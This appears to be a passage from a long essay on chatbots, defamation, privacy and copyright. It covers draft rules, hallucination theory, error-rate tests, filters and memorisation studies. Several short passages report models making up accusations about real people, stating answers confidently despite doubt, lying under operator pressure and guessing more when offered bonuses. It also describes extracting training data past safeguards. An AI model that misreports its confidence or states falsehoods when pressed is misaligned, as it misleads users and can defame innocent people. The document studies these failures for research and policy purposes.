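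Honest negative reviews mix opinion with fact. "I think the pharmacist waters down the medicine" sounds like an opinion but implies a fact that an inspector could check. The Supreme Court held in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990) that a phrase such as "in my opinion" does not protect an accusation like that. A customer who received the wrong tablets can say so, and a model can help her say it well. The model should not invent a rude assistant or a second mistake to make the review livelier. A user who has never been to the pharmacy and wants ten bad reviews of it has no honest experience to describe.

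Reported allegations are harder to handle. In many legal systems, a person who repeats an accusation is as responsible for it as the person who first made it, with exceptions for fair reports of court proceedings and some other official business. "Prosecutors have charged him with fraud, which he denies" can be accurate when "he is a fraudster" is not. A rule should require the model to include who made the accusation, the stage of the proceedings, any denial and any outcome. The outcome is easy to miss because a man who was awaiting trial when the developer collected the training data may have been acquitted by the time someone asks about him.

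Calling a text fiction does not always avoid liability. In *Bindrim v. Mitchell* (1979), a California appeal court upheld damages against a novelist whose character ran nude therapy sessions. She had changed the therapist's name and appearance, but people who knew the psychologist Paul Bindrim recognised him. A block on his name would have missed the character. A cautious rule might permit invented events involving real people but not realistic crimes or sexual acts. It would also block some scenes in legitimate political novels and plays, which writers would have to write themselves.

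### Wikipedia's rule on living people

Wikipedia's volunteer editors often cannot establish whether a claim is true either. In 2005, a hoax linking the journalist John Seigenthaler to the Kennedy assassinations stayed in his Wikipedia biography for about four months. Later that year, editors introduced a policy on living people. Under it, contentious material about a living person that is unsourced or poorly sourced "must be removed immediately and without waiting for discussion". The policy applies to praise as well as criticism, and editors don't have to prove the material false.

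The policy is stricter about people who are not public figures. Editors should seriously consider leaving out a criminal accusation against such a person unless a court has convicted them. For public figures, a relevant allegation can stay if several reliable publications have documented it, even if the subject dislikes it. Articles should not include anyone's home address or telephone number.

The great advantage for a chatbot is that it has to check whether a source supports a claim, instead of whether the claim is false. A program can do this by comparing two texts. This check would have caught the murder story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, which had no source. It would also have caught the accusation against Jonathan Turley, but only if the program tried to open the cited newspaper article instead of just checking that the answer contained a citation.

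The test also blocks true statements. A model without web search could say almost nothing bad about any living person, even a politician whose conviction appears in thousands of training documents. Somebody also has to decide which publications are reliable. Wikipedia's editors argue about this in public and can change their minds, whereas an AI company would decide privately for millions of users and would certainly be accused of political bias. Editors can also remove a bad sentence after it appears because other people can see the page, but a chatbot's answer is private, so the check has to happen before the user receives it.

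### Judging a disclosure by its context

A source test does not protect privacy, since Brack's mobile number has a good source. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a more useful idea in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). She argues that people share information in a particular setting, which has its own norms about where the information may go next. In her view, a disclosure violates privacy when it breaks those norms, so information is not simply private or public.

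To assess a disclosure, one identifies whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is, and the terms on which it is shared. Brack gave the shop her address so that it could deliver her order. Those terms allow the shop to give the address to a courier, but they do not cover a stranger who asks a chatbot for it. That remains true after the leak, because putting the list online did not change what Brack had agreed to. OpenAI's distinction between a mayor's two telephone numbers fits this theory well, as does its refusal to treat everything on the internet as public.

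The theory is harder to apply to training data, because most of the five facts are missing. A model may have learned the address without any record that it came from a delivery list. It also has no information about whether the user is Brack's sister or a violent former partner. *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah et al., 2023) tested earlier models and found that GPT-4 revealed private information in 39% of the situations where people would have withheld it, and ChatGPT in 57%. Those tests described the setting to the model, which makes the judgement easier than it is with scraped text.

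A drafter can handle missing context with defaults. A rule might allow contact details that people publish for their work and forbid home addresses and personal numbers, so the model doesn't have to work out each person's expectations. Such a rule is somewhat less flexible than the theory, but testers can check it.

### Rules on copying protected text

Copyright disputes have produced two rules that bind developers from outside. In October 2023, Concord and other music publishers sued Anthropic over song lyrics. In January 2025, a federal judge in California approved an agreement that settled part of the dispute. Anthropic admitted no wrongdoing but promised to keep its existing guardrails against reproducing the publishers' lyrics and to apply similar ones to future models. It may change the guardrails as long as they do not become materially less effective.

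If the guardrails fail, the publishers can notify Anthropic, which must then investigate promptly and explain in writing how it will fix the problem, or state that it does not intend to. The agreement prevents Anthropic from weakening the guardrails but sets no numerical standard for how well they must work. It covers only these publishers' songs, so a novelist would gain nothing from it directly.

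The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is broader. Developers that sign its copyright chapter promise "appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards to stop their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. They also must forbid infringing uses in their terms and give copyright owners a contact point for complaints. The commitment applies even when another company builds the final product. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

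Words such as "appropriate", "proportionate" and "infringing" would fail the SafePyramid checklist. A developer could replace them with a limit on consecutive copied words, which software can count. But no word limit reliably separates lawful from unlawful copying. The EU's Court of Justice held in the *Infopaq* case in 2009 that an eleven-word extract can be protected if it expresses the author's own creativity. A critic, however, may be entitled to quote several paragraphs. A word limit is therefore a practical approximation, and works best with a complaints procedure like the one in the Concord agreement.

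### Two draft rules and six requests

The following drafts combine these ideas. The lists and numbers are only examples.

- **Damaging claims:** The system must not state or imply as fact that an identifiable living person or existing company has broken the law, deceived or abused someone, or endangered people through bad work, unless a source in its input supports the claim. The source must be an official record or a report from a publisher on a list that the developer makes public. The answer must not be more certain than the source, and must give the outcome of any proceedings if the input contains it.
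- **Disclosures:** The system must not reveal a living person's home address, personal contact details, identity or account numbers, or health information. It must not reproduce more than 50 consecutive words of a copyrighted text, or ten of a song or poem. This applies to training data and web pages alike, and to completing a record that the user has begun.

The rule on damaging claims needs two exceptions. The system may help users describe their own experiences if it adds no facts. It may also write satire or fiction about real people if the text itself makes clear that the events are invented and does not accuse anyone of a realistic crime or sexual act. The rule on disclosures does not apply to material that the user has supplied in full, the person concerned has deliberately made public, or the copyright owner has licensed.

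| Request | Rule on damaging claims | Rule on disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| "Has this minister been convicted of bribery?" The judgment is among the search results. | Allowed, with the judgment as the source | Allowed |
| "I heard that Ottilie Brack steals drugs. Is that true?" | The system may not confirm it, but may report what reliable sources say | Allowed |
| "Write a review. The pharmacy gave me someone else's tablets." | Allowed, without extra facts | Allowed, as the user supplied the details |
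| "Write a satire in which our mayor sells the town hall to Martians." | Allowed | Allowed |
| "Where does this judge live?" | Allowed, as an address accuses nobody | Forbidden, though the system may give the court's address |
| "Print page 50 of this year's bestselling novel." | Allowed, unless the page itself accuses a real person | Forbidden beyond 50 words, though a summary is allowed |

The true conviction is an easy case only because the search results include the court judgment. If the user has turned web search off, the rule forbids a correct answer that the model could give from its training data. A developer could exempt very well-known cases but would need a way to recognise them, and models also state invented convictions fluently. It seems better to accept losing some correct answers and have the system suggest a search.

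If the system looks into the rumour and finds the trial report, it can explain that Brack testified against a colleague who stole drugs, which may be how the rumour started. If it finds nothing, it can say so. Either answer repeats the accusation only to someone who has already heard it. In both cases, the system should not declare Brack innocent of everything.

The judge's home address justifies the strictest treatment. In 2020, a lawyer who had appeared before the American federal judge Esther Salas went to her home in New Jersey, killed her son and wounded her husband. Congress later passed a law that lets federal judges have their addresses removed from many websites. People with a legitimate reason to contact a judge can write to the court, so an absolute ban on disclosing the home address would hardly hinder them. An absolute ban on false accusations would be harder to obey, because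 even a system that checks its sources will sometimes misread one.

A user could get around the word limit by asking for the first 50 words of a page of the novel, then the next 50, and would soon have the whole chapter. To prevent this, the developer would have to count copied words across the whole conversation, and preferably across all of a user's conversations, which means keeping a record of what each person has asked for.

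## Preventing false statements about real people

The draft rule on damaging claims bars a model from stating that Ottilie Brack stole drugs unless a source supports the claim. Building a model that follows the rule is harder than writing it, because a model produces true and false sentences by the same process. Developers can train the model to respond that it lacks the information, give it source documents, check its claims against them, and filter out any remaining accusations. How well each safeguard works depends on where the false statement came from.

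### Why models invent facts about little-known people

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 three times for lead author Adam Kalai's birthday in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Models seldom get Albert Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears on many web pages. A birthday is an arbitrary fact, which means nothing else about the person helps predict it. A model can spell words correctly in new sentences because spelling follows patterns, but it can get a birthday only from text that states it. If the training text never gave Ottilie Brack's birthday, every date is about equally probable, but the model still has to continue the words "Ottilie Brack was born on" in some way.

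Invented crimes probably arise in a similar way. The model has learned from thousands of trial reports what usually follows a name in them. That would explain why the false stories are so believable. The story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, for example, included the correct maximum sentence.

Kalai and his co-authors calculate a minimum error rate on arbitrary facts for a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained further to be a chatbot. They assume that the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match real frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain. The paper finds that a calibrated base model's error rate on arbitrary facts is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in its training text.

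Suppose the text contains ten statements about birthdays. Five give Einstein's, three give a mayor's, one gives Brack's and one gives her colleague's. The singleton rate is the share of statements that are the only one about their subject, which here is two out of ten, or 20%.

The reasoning comes from a method that Alan Turing devised for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 20 of the 100 birds a birdwatcher has recorded belong to species she has seen only once, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next bird will be a species new to her. Likewise, if a fifth of the birthday statements in the training data concern people whose birthday appears only once, about a fifth of later questions will concern people whose birthday never appeared. The model's errors come mainly from these missing people. It may well have memorised the birthdays that appeared once, and their number is used only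 to estimate how many others are missing.

The full bound includes some corrections:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, E is the number of possible wrong answers, N is the number of statements in the training text, and δ measures how far the model is from calibrated. The bound holds with at least 99% probability. For birthdays, E is 364. If the text contains 100 million birthday statements and 20 million of them are singletons, the bound for a perfectly calibrated model is 20% minus 0.5% minus 1.5%, or about 18%. With only ten statements, the third term would be large enough to make the bound meaningless.

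The 18% error rate applies if users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. If users ask more often about neighbours and job applicants, the rate will be higher.

The proof relies on writing true statements being at least as hard as recognising them. Any model can be used as a judge that accepts statements the model gives more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues test this judge on an equal mixture of true statements and random false ones, and show that the model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate when judging. For birthdays that the training text never mentioned, the judge can only guess and is wrong half the time, so nearly every such birthday the model writes will be wrong. An earlier version of the bound, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), did not cover questions from users or the answer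 "I don't know".

### What the bound does not show

The bound does not apply to a model that is free to decline. A program that looked up birthdays in a reliable list, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never state a wrong one. It would be badly calibrated, because people who write about birthdays rarely write that they don't know them. In the formula, δ would be large and the minimum error rate would fall to zero. A base model guesses because it imitates its training text, but later training can teach it to decline. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated afterwards, so developers do not have to preserve calibration.

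Some researchers maintain that hallucination is inevitable in any language model. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) reviews a proof of this by diagonalisation. Roughly, the proof takes the answers a model would give and defines the "truth" to differ from them. It allows exactly one correct output for each question, so "I don't know" normally counts as a failure. The proof shows that no model can answer every possible question correctly, but it does not show that every model must accuse innocent people.

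The bound also gives no minimum rate for invented convictions. "Has Ottilie Brack ever been convicted?" has only one wrong answer, so E is 1, the second term is 2, and the result is negative whatever the singleton rate is. The theorem explains why models invent details such as dates and article titles, but developers have to measure how often they invent crimes.

### How a familiar name switches off "I don't know"

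*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a paper by Anthropic researchers, examines what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, answers a question. The researchers traced patterns of activity inside the model. By default, one group of these patterns leads it to reply that it cannot answer. When a question contains a name the model recognises, other patterns become active and suppress this default.

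The model answered "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers had made up. When they switched on the patterns for a known name, the model said that Batkin played chess.

The mechanism can also fail without interference, because the model may recognise a name but lack the requested fact. When the researchers asked for a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one he had not written. His name was apparently familiar enough to switch off the default, although the model could not reliably connect him with his papers.

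If larger models work in the same way, a person mentioned in a few documents may be at greater risk than one mentioned in none. A model might decline to discuss someone whose name it doesn't recognise, but recognise Brack's name from the trial report and invent the rest. Holmen's case shows that people with no public role are also at risk.

Newer models also claim to recognise people they probably do not. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) showed three commercial models the names of 995 public figures and similar generated names, and told the models not to guess. They had removed any generated names that belonged to well-known people. For generated names unrelated to the public figures, Claude Sonnet 5.5 claimed to recognise a specific person in 5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Luna in 15% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 20%. A few of these claims could be right, since a generated name may belong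 to a real person, but most are probably false.

### Measured error rates

OpenAI used to report results on PersonQA, a test that asks about publicly available facts concerning individuals. Willison's *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* quotes the company as saying that the test "aims to elicit hallucinations". In April 2025, the now-obsolete models o1, o3 and o4-mini gave false answers to 16%, 33% and 48% of the questions respectively, according to Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors*. OpenAI's figures showed that o3 also gave more correct answers than o1, 59% against 47%, because it declined to answer less often.

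OpenAI's recent system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, use a different test. The company takes ChatGPT conversations in which users reported a factual error, has the new model answer again, and counts how often it makes any error and how often it repeats the reported one. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports slightly fewer errors than for GPT-5.5 and significantly fewer repetitions. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports substantially fewer errors again.

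The new test is closer to ordinary use, but it mixes questions about people with questions about other topics. OpenAI warns that it selected conversations prone to errors, so the error rate among all conversations should be much lower. In Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy say that the Astra card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

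Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also from September, reports results on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions on 41 topics that models take without search. The score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, and declining counts as zero. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57, slightly below its predecessor, Mythos 5, but within the margin of error. Mythos 5.1 declined less often, so it gave more correct answers and more wrong ones.

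A net score can hide how often a model makes false statements, which matters to a person whose reputation is at stake. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly and 3% wrongly scores 0.57, as does one that answers 78% correctly and 21% wrongly. The second model is more useful for a quiz, but it makes seven times as many false statements.

Error rates also depend on whether one counts claims or answers. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%, new data shows* reports that 0.8% of claims by GPT-5.2, an older model, were wrong, while 5.8% of its answers contained at least one major error. Longer answers contain more claims, so they are more likely to contain an error. At 0.8% per claim, a biography with ten claims would have about an 8% chance of containing at least one error if the errors were independent.

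The language of a question can affect how accurately a model answers about people who are known only locally. The ECLeKTic test takes questions from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language and asks them in others. Questions in English about a Norwegian mayor would pose the same difficulty. According to hugobowne's summary, *Honesty & Hallucinations*, the lowest rate of wrong answers on ECLeKTic among the Claude models compared in April 2026 was 12.1%.

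None of these tests separates damaging errors from harmless ones, so a wrong birthday and an invented murder each count as one mistake. Suppose 5% of a model's answers about people contain an error, and one error in 500 is a serious accusation. Then one answer in 10,000 is potentially defamatory. Both figures are invented for illustration, and developers do not publish the real value of the second. Without it, nobody can tell whether a model with half as many errors also makes half as many false accusations, because it might get fewer birthdays wrong but still confuse witnesses with defendants just as often.

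OpenAI already has a method that could supply the missing figure. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it took a sample of past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model write a new final answer to each, and used software to label the results. It forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 answers would violate its harassment policy. The method can evidently estimate the rate of something that happens less than once in 10,000 answers, but defamation would be harder to label than harassment because somebody would have to check whether each accusation was true.

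### Training a model to decline

Most tests give a model one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so guessing can only raise its score. A developer whose model declines to answer when it should will therefore drop in the rankings. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine give no credit for admitting ignorance. They think this scoring is why hallucination persists despite so much work to reduce it.

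Their remedy is to state a confidence target in each question, for example by instructing the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident, because a wrong answer loses nine points and "I don't know" scores zero. A correct answer earns one point. For a target t, the penalty for a wrong answer is t/(1 − t) points. With the 90% target, a model that is 80% sure has an expected score of 0.8 − (0.2 × 9) = −1, so it should decline. At 95%, the expected score is 0.95 − (0.05 × 9) = +0.5, so it should answer.

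A developer could set a higher confidence target for accusations than for chemistry. With a target of 99.9%, a model would lose 999 points for a wrong accusation. Kalai and colleagues do not propose this, and they consider it impractical to match every penalty to the real harm. But a separate target for a few kinds of damaging claim seems manageable.

Declining to answer can greatly reduce errors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. The older o4-mini declined 1% of them, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. Its error rate was 49 percentage points lower, and its share of correct answers was two points lower. Even so, it was wrong on more than half of the questions it did answer.

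This training mainly removes guesses about people for whom the model has little information. It leaves errors that the model rates as highly probable. If twenty websites repeat a false rumour about a politician, the model may assign the rumour a high probability. It may also assign a high probability to a false statement about someone because the person's name is familiar.

A model can also state an answer confidently when it is unsure. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that it had found a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 did this.

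Instructions can also lead a model to make false statements. Another test in Anthropic's September report measures whether a model will contradict its own stated beliefs under pressure. Mythos 5.1 did so more often than most recent Claude models, usually because an operator's instructions asked it to and it judged the falsehood harmless. The examples were conspiracy theories, such as the claim that the moon landing was faked. A model that wrongly judged a false rumour about a local pharmacist to be harmless could likewise repeat it when instructed to.

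### Retrieval and mistaken identity

With retrieval, the model can answer from documents instead of relying on its parameters, and those documents can be newer than its training data.

In *FActScore*, Min and colleagues (2023) had several AI systems write short biographies of people with Wikipedia articles, then checked each claim separately against Wikipedia. The articles supported 58% of ChatGPT's claims and 71% of those from Perplexity, which searched the web. These systems are long out of date, and search was not the only difference between them. However, even Perplexity did much worse on rarely mentioned people, so search did not make up for a lack of public information.

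Retrieval does not remove the reward for guessing either. Kalai and colleagues point out that, under the usual scoring, a model whose search finds nothing still does better by guessing than by reporting that it found nothing.

Retrieval can also lead a model to confuse people who share a name, because search engines match words rather than people. Suppose 50 people named Peter Hansen appear on the web and one went to prison for fraud. Newspapers reported his trial, so the reports rank high in a search for any Peter Hansen. A user who asks about a plumber with that name may get an answer based on two pages from the plumber's website and three reports about the fraudster. Each page is accurate, but if the model treats all five as being about one man, it will wrongly describe the plumber as having gone to prison for fraud.

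Firms with similar names face the same risk, which affected the Munich publishers and apparently Wolf River Electric. People sometimes confuse namesakes too, but they usually notice if one lives in Aarhus and the other in Chicago. News reports often leave out such details, and a model that has to write one short summary may not mention that the identity is uncertain.

Wang and Song tested models for a related mistake, in which a model adds remembered facts about a famous person to a text about an ordinary person with the same name. They wrote short texts about ordinary people who shared names with celebrities. The models had to state each person's occupation, age and country using only the text, or answer that they could not tell.

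When a text contradicted the celebrity's biography, for example by describing a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg, none of the three models used memorized facts about the celebrity. When a text said only that the person had joined a choir, GPT-5.6 Luna supplied the celebrity's occupation in 17% of cases, age group in 15% and country in 7%. It never did this with the unrelated generated names. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash never did this with any name.

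A detailed web page therefore protects an ordinary person better than a vague page does. A man who shares his name with a notorious murderer has reason to worry if the page about him mentions only his choir, although the experiment did not involve crimes or web searches.

Incentives made the problem worse. When Wang and Song promised GPT-5.6 Luna a bonus for each specific answer, the rate for occupations rose from 17% to 29%. Even a threat to remove inaccurate annotators raised it to 26%. These results fit Kalai and colleagues' account of why models guess.

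A one-sentence reminder that the person might share a name with a celebrity reduced the rate to zero, as did replacing the name with a neutral label. However, the reminder made the model too cautious about gender, and its accuracy on texts that indicated the person's gender fell from 86% to 78%.

For web search, a developer could require the model to find a matching detail besides the name, such as an employer, town or date of birth, before combining information from two pages. If it found none, it would keep the pages separate and tell the user that they may concern different people. This would help prevent a plumber named Peter Hansen from being confused with someone else of the same name. However, many pages about the same person share no detail besides the name, so some answers would be vaguer than necessary.

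### Checking each claim against its source

A claim checker reviews the finished answer before the user sees it. It splits the answer into separate claims, finds the passage meant to support each one, and uses a second model to decide whether it does. The system can then delete an unsupported claim or weaken it to match the source. For "Ottilie Brack, a pharmacist, was convicted of stealing drugs in March", the checker would look for support for her occupation, the conviction, the crime and the date. The trial report would support her occupation but contradict the conviction.

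This removes claims that have no source, including most of what a model adds from memory. It can also catch misreadings, which retrieval does not correct. A model can be given the correct report and still blame the wrong person, as Microsoft's Copilot seems to have done when it attributed the crimes in Martin Bernklau's court reports to him.

The method fails when the source is wrong or is about someone else. If an answer states that Peter Hansen went to prison and a newspaper reported this about another Peter Hansen, the claim passes because the two texts match. In Wang and Song's experiment, 98.6% of GPT-5.6 Luna's unsupported answers were true of the celebrity, so a checker that looked up only the name would have approved nearly all of them. A checker must therefore require the same second matching detail as the search step and verify that the source is about the same person.

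Checking each claim in an answer separately can also miss what the claims imply together. Suppose an answer says, "Brack worked at the pharmacy. Drugs disappeared. She appeared in court." Each sentence is true, but most readers would conclude that she was the thief. To catch this, the checker would have to assess what an ordinary reader would conclude from the whole answer, which is closer to what a court does and harder to automate.

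The checker is a model that makes mistakes. Min and colleagues found that an automatic version of their method estimated a system's overall score to within two percentage points of the human result. That is accurate enough to compare systems, but wrongly approved claims can cancel out wrongly rejected ones in an average, so an accurate overall score does not protect a person from a false claim that the checker approved.

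Checking also takes time and computing power, since the second model has to run for every claim. A developer could reduce both by checking only damaging claims about identifiable people and companies, the only claims the draft rule covers.

### Filtering accusations

An output filter can catch accusations that got past the earlier safeguards, including those a user deliberately requested. Its main weakness is that it will stop far more harmless answers than harmful ones, even if it is accurate, because false accusations are rare.

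Suppose one answer in 10,000 is defamatory, and a filter catches 95% of these but wrongly stops 1% of the rest. Out of a million answers, 100 are defamatory, and the filter catches 95 of them. It also stops 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless answers, or about 105 for each defamatory one it catches. Catching all 100 would only lower this ratio to about 100 to one. To stop just one harmless answer for each defamatory one, the filter could wrongly stop only about one in 10,500 harmless answers.

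It helps to have a first program set aside the answers that accuse no one, which are most of them. Suppose 10,000 of the million answers accuse an identifiable person or company, and these include all 100 defamatory ones. The filter then needs to judge only those 10,000.

| Answers the filter judges | False-alarm rate | Harmless answers stopped | Harmless answers stopped for each defamatory one caught |
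|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 | 1% | 9,999 | 105 |
| The 10,000 that accuse someone | 1% | 99 | 1 |
| The 10,000 that accuse someone | 20% | 1,980 | 21 |

The last row is probably more realistic than the one above it. A 1% false-alarm rate is easy when most answers are recipes and computer code, but much harder when every answer contains an accusation and the filter has to separate true accusations from false ones. The harmless answers it stops would also be more valuable, because they include accurate reports of fraud, abuse and corruption.

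Such a filter misses damaging statements that do not look like accusations. "Brack no longer works with medicines" does not mention a crime, but it could lose her a job. A user can also ask for the same story told through hints or as a poem. If the developer then makes the filter more sensitive, false alarms increase again.

It would be better to use the filter to choose which answers to check than to block them. In the last row of the table, it would flag 2,075 answers per million. The system could run a new search for each flagged answer and check the accusation against the results. If each check cost five cents, the developer would pay about $104 per million answers, or just over a dollar for each defamatory answer flagged. When the filter flagged the answer to a harmless question, the user would usually still get it after a few more seconds.

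## Measuring what a model discloses from its training data

The draft rule on disclosures forbids a model from revealing Ottilie Brack's mobile number. To judge whether a model follows the rule, a tester must find out what the model has memorised and how easily someone could extract it. A correct number in an answer is not enough to show that the model memorised it, because the user may have typed most of it or the model may have guessed.

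### Three forms of memorisation

Researchers look for memorisation in three forms:

- **Verbatim memorisation:** the model can reproduce a passage of its training data exactly. The standard test takes 100 tokens of training text, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it produces the other 50 (about 38 words) without a single difference.
- **Near-verbatim memorisation:** the model can reproduce the passage with small differences. A tester might allow up to five changed, added or missing tokens.
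- **Factual memorisation:** the model connects a person with a fact, whatever words the question uses. It might name Brack's employer correctly in a sentence that resembles nothing in the training data.

Each form needs its own test. A model might complete the line from the leaked customer list with Brack's number but give a wrong number when someone asks for it directly.

Language models are much more likely to reproduce text verbatim if it occurs many times in their training data. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, measured this effect with seven small open models whose training data included emails from the American energy company Enron. They ran 63 batches of 5,000 prompts and searched the output for 86,689 email addresses from that data. The models produced three of the 1,806 addresses that occurred once and 1,191 (about one in four) of the 4,422 that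 occurred at least 50 times. The rate hardly changed up to 13 occurrences and then climbed steeply. An address can occur many times if it is part of a signature that people copy into every reply.

Larger models also memorise more. Four of the seven models differed only in size. When given prompts that contained no text from any real email, the version with 160 million parameters produced an average of six real addresses per batch, and the version with 1.4 billion produced 263.

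The third factor is how much of the original text the prompt contains. More context usually increases disclosure, because it leaves fewer plausible continuations. In the Enron experiment, adding the first twelve words of real emails to the prompt raised the number of phone numbers the largest model produced per batch from 76 to 180. The number of email addresses rose only slightly, from 374 to 413.

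*What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) reviews earlier research showing that near-verbatim recall is especially common in larger models. Repetition and context presumably increase it too. In Staufer's own experiments on factual recall, models held more facts about people with a large web presence, which is a kind of repetition. Larger models were more certain of the facts they held, but did not always hold more of them. Adding true background about the person to the prompt lowered the scores, possibly because it made other answers plausible.

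### Comparison with unseen text

A model can reproduce a sentence from its training data without having memorised it. Almost any model could correctly continue "She was born in Copenhagen, the capital of", whether or not that sentence was in its training data. A match is evidence of memorisation only if the model continues text from its training data more accurately than similar text it was not trained on.

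Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues made this comparison in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (July 2026), using OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data. They matched 5,000 Wikipedia passages the model had seen with 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024, after its training data ended. The model received 50 tokens of each passage and had to continue it.

The model reproduced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of the training passages. Passages outside the training data gave an estimated false-positive rate of 1.84%, so ordinary prediction would account for about 24% of the apparent memorisation. A tester who used only the training passages would have counted those matches as memorisation too.

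When the model had to reproduce 50 tokens, the two rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. The second figure came from a single passage, which the researchers found the model had probably seen after all. Long matches are therefore much better evidence than short ones that a model saw a text in training.

Other methods fail the same comparison. One earlier technique searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a chosen sentence, and counts the sentence as memorised if it finds one. Cooper and his co-authors used this technique to make Llama 2 13B produce a famous saying by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky. The technique worked equally well for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained.

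The comparison can also help to judge a single passage. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model has memorised Brack's line from the customer list. She collects 999 lines from similar lists that shops compiled after the model's training ended, and calculates how probable the model finds the correct ending of each line. If four of them score at least as high as Brack's, the result is

(1 + 4) / (999 + 1) = 0.5%

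If the model had never seen Brack's line, there would be at most a 0.5% chance of a result this low. With 999 comparison lines, the figure cannot fall below 0.1%, and a lower figure would require more lines.

The calculation is unreliable if the lists being compared differ in other ways. If the newer lists put telephone numbers in a different format, for example, the model might score badly on them for that reason alone. Large surveys also produce false alarms. A tester who accepts a 1% error rate and checks 10,000 lines that the model has not memorised should expect about 100 of them to look memorised. A high result does not rule out disclosure either, since a different prompt might still produce Brack's number.

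### How many attempts a disclosure takes

A chatbot's answers to the same prompt vary. If one query yields a passage with probability p, the chance that it does not is 1 − p. The chance that n independent queries all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each query has a 1% chance of producing the passage (p = 0.01), the passage has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 queries (n = 100). Raising that chance to 95% would take about 300 queries.

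Hayes and co-authors proposed this measure in 2025 as an alternative to the standard test, in which the model always chooses the most probable next token. The model therefore gives the same answer every time, so the test cannot distinguish a passage that would appear in one answer in ten from one that would appear in one in a million.

Anyone who has a model's parameters can calculate the probability that it will output a given passage in response to a prompt by multiplying the probabilities of the passage's successive tokens. Outsiders who test a commercial chatbot usually cannot see those probabilities, so they have to repeat the query. If the passage never appears in 100 attempts, the probability of getting it on any one attempt could still be almost 3%.

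Cooper and his co-authors found passages that a model had clearly memorised but that nobody could realistically extract. If each query has a 10⁻²¹ chance of producing a passage, a 95% chance of extracting it requires about 3 × 10²¹ queries, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand queries per second. They therefore want researchers to call a passage extractable only if it passes the comparison with unseen text and appears within a realistic number of queries.

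A rule on disclosure should use the second condition, because a number that never appears can't harm Brack. The first condition may matter more to a copyright owner who argues that the model itself is an illegal copy.

### From short passages to whole books

Nicholas Carlini and co-authors showed in 2021 that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could reproduce personal information from its training data word for word, as Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) recount in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*. In 2023, Milad Nasr and co-authors extracted training data from ChatGPT despite its safeguards. They did not know what OpenAI had trained it on, so they counted only passages of at least 50 tokens that exactly matched a collection of text OpenAI had probably used. The longest was just over 4,000 characters, according to Ahmed, Cooper and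 colleagues (2026) in *Extracting books from production language models*.

In 2025, A. Feder Cooper and co-authors studied the extraction of books from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Starting from a short opening passage, they got Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to reproduce the entire first Harry Potter novel almost word for word. Their method of choosing tokens is available to someone who runs the model but not to the user of a typical chatbot.

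The July 2026 paper tested the same model with stricter controls. For each of four books in the training data, the researchers chose a newer book by the same author, published after the training data ended. They counted a passage of the older book as memorised only if Llama gave it a higher probability than any 50-token passage of the newer book. They first had to remove quotations from the newer books. For example, the recent Hunger Games novel repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had almost certainly seen.

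By this measure, Llama had memorised almost nothing of *Killer Instinct* and just under a third of *We Were Eight Years in Power* (31.3%), but more than half of *The Hunger Games* (53.3%) and over two thirds of *The Da Vinci Code* (68.5%). Much less was extractable. With 100,000 queries per passage, someone could reliably recover 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* verbatim, or 18.7% near-verbatim.

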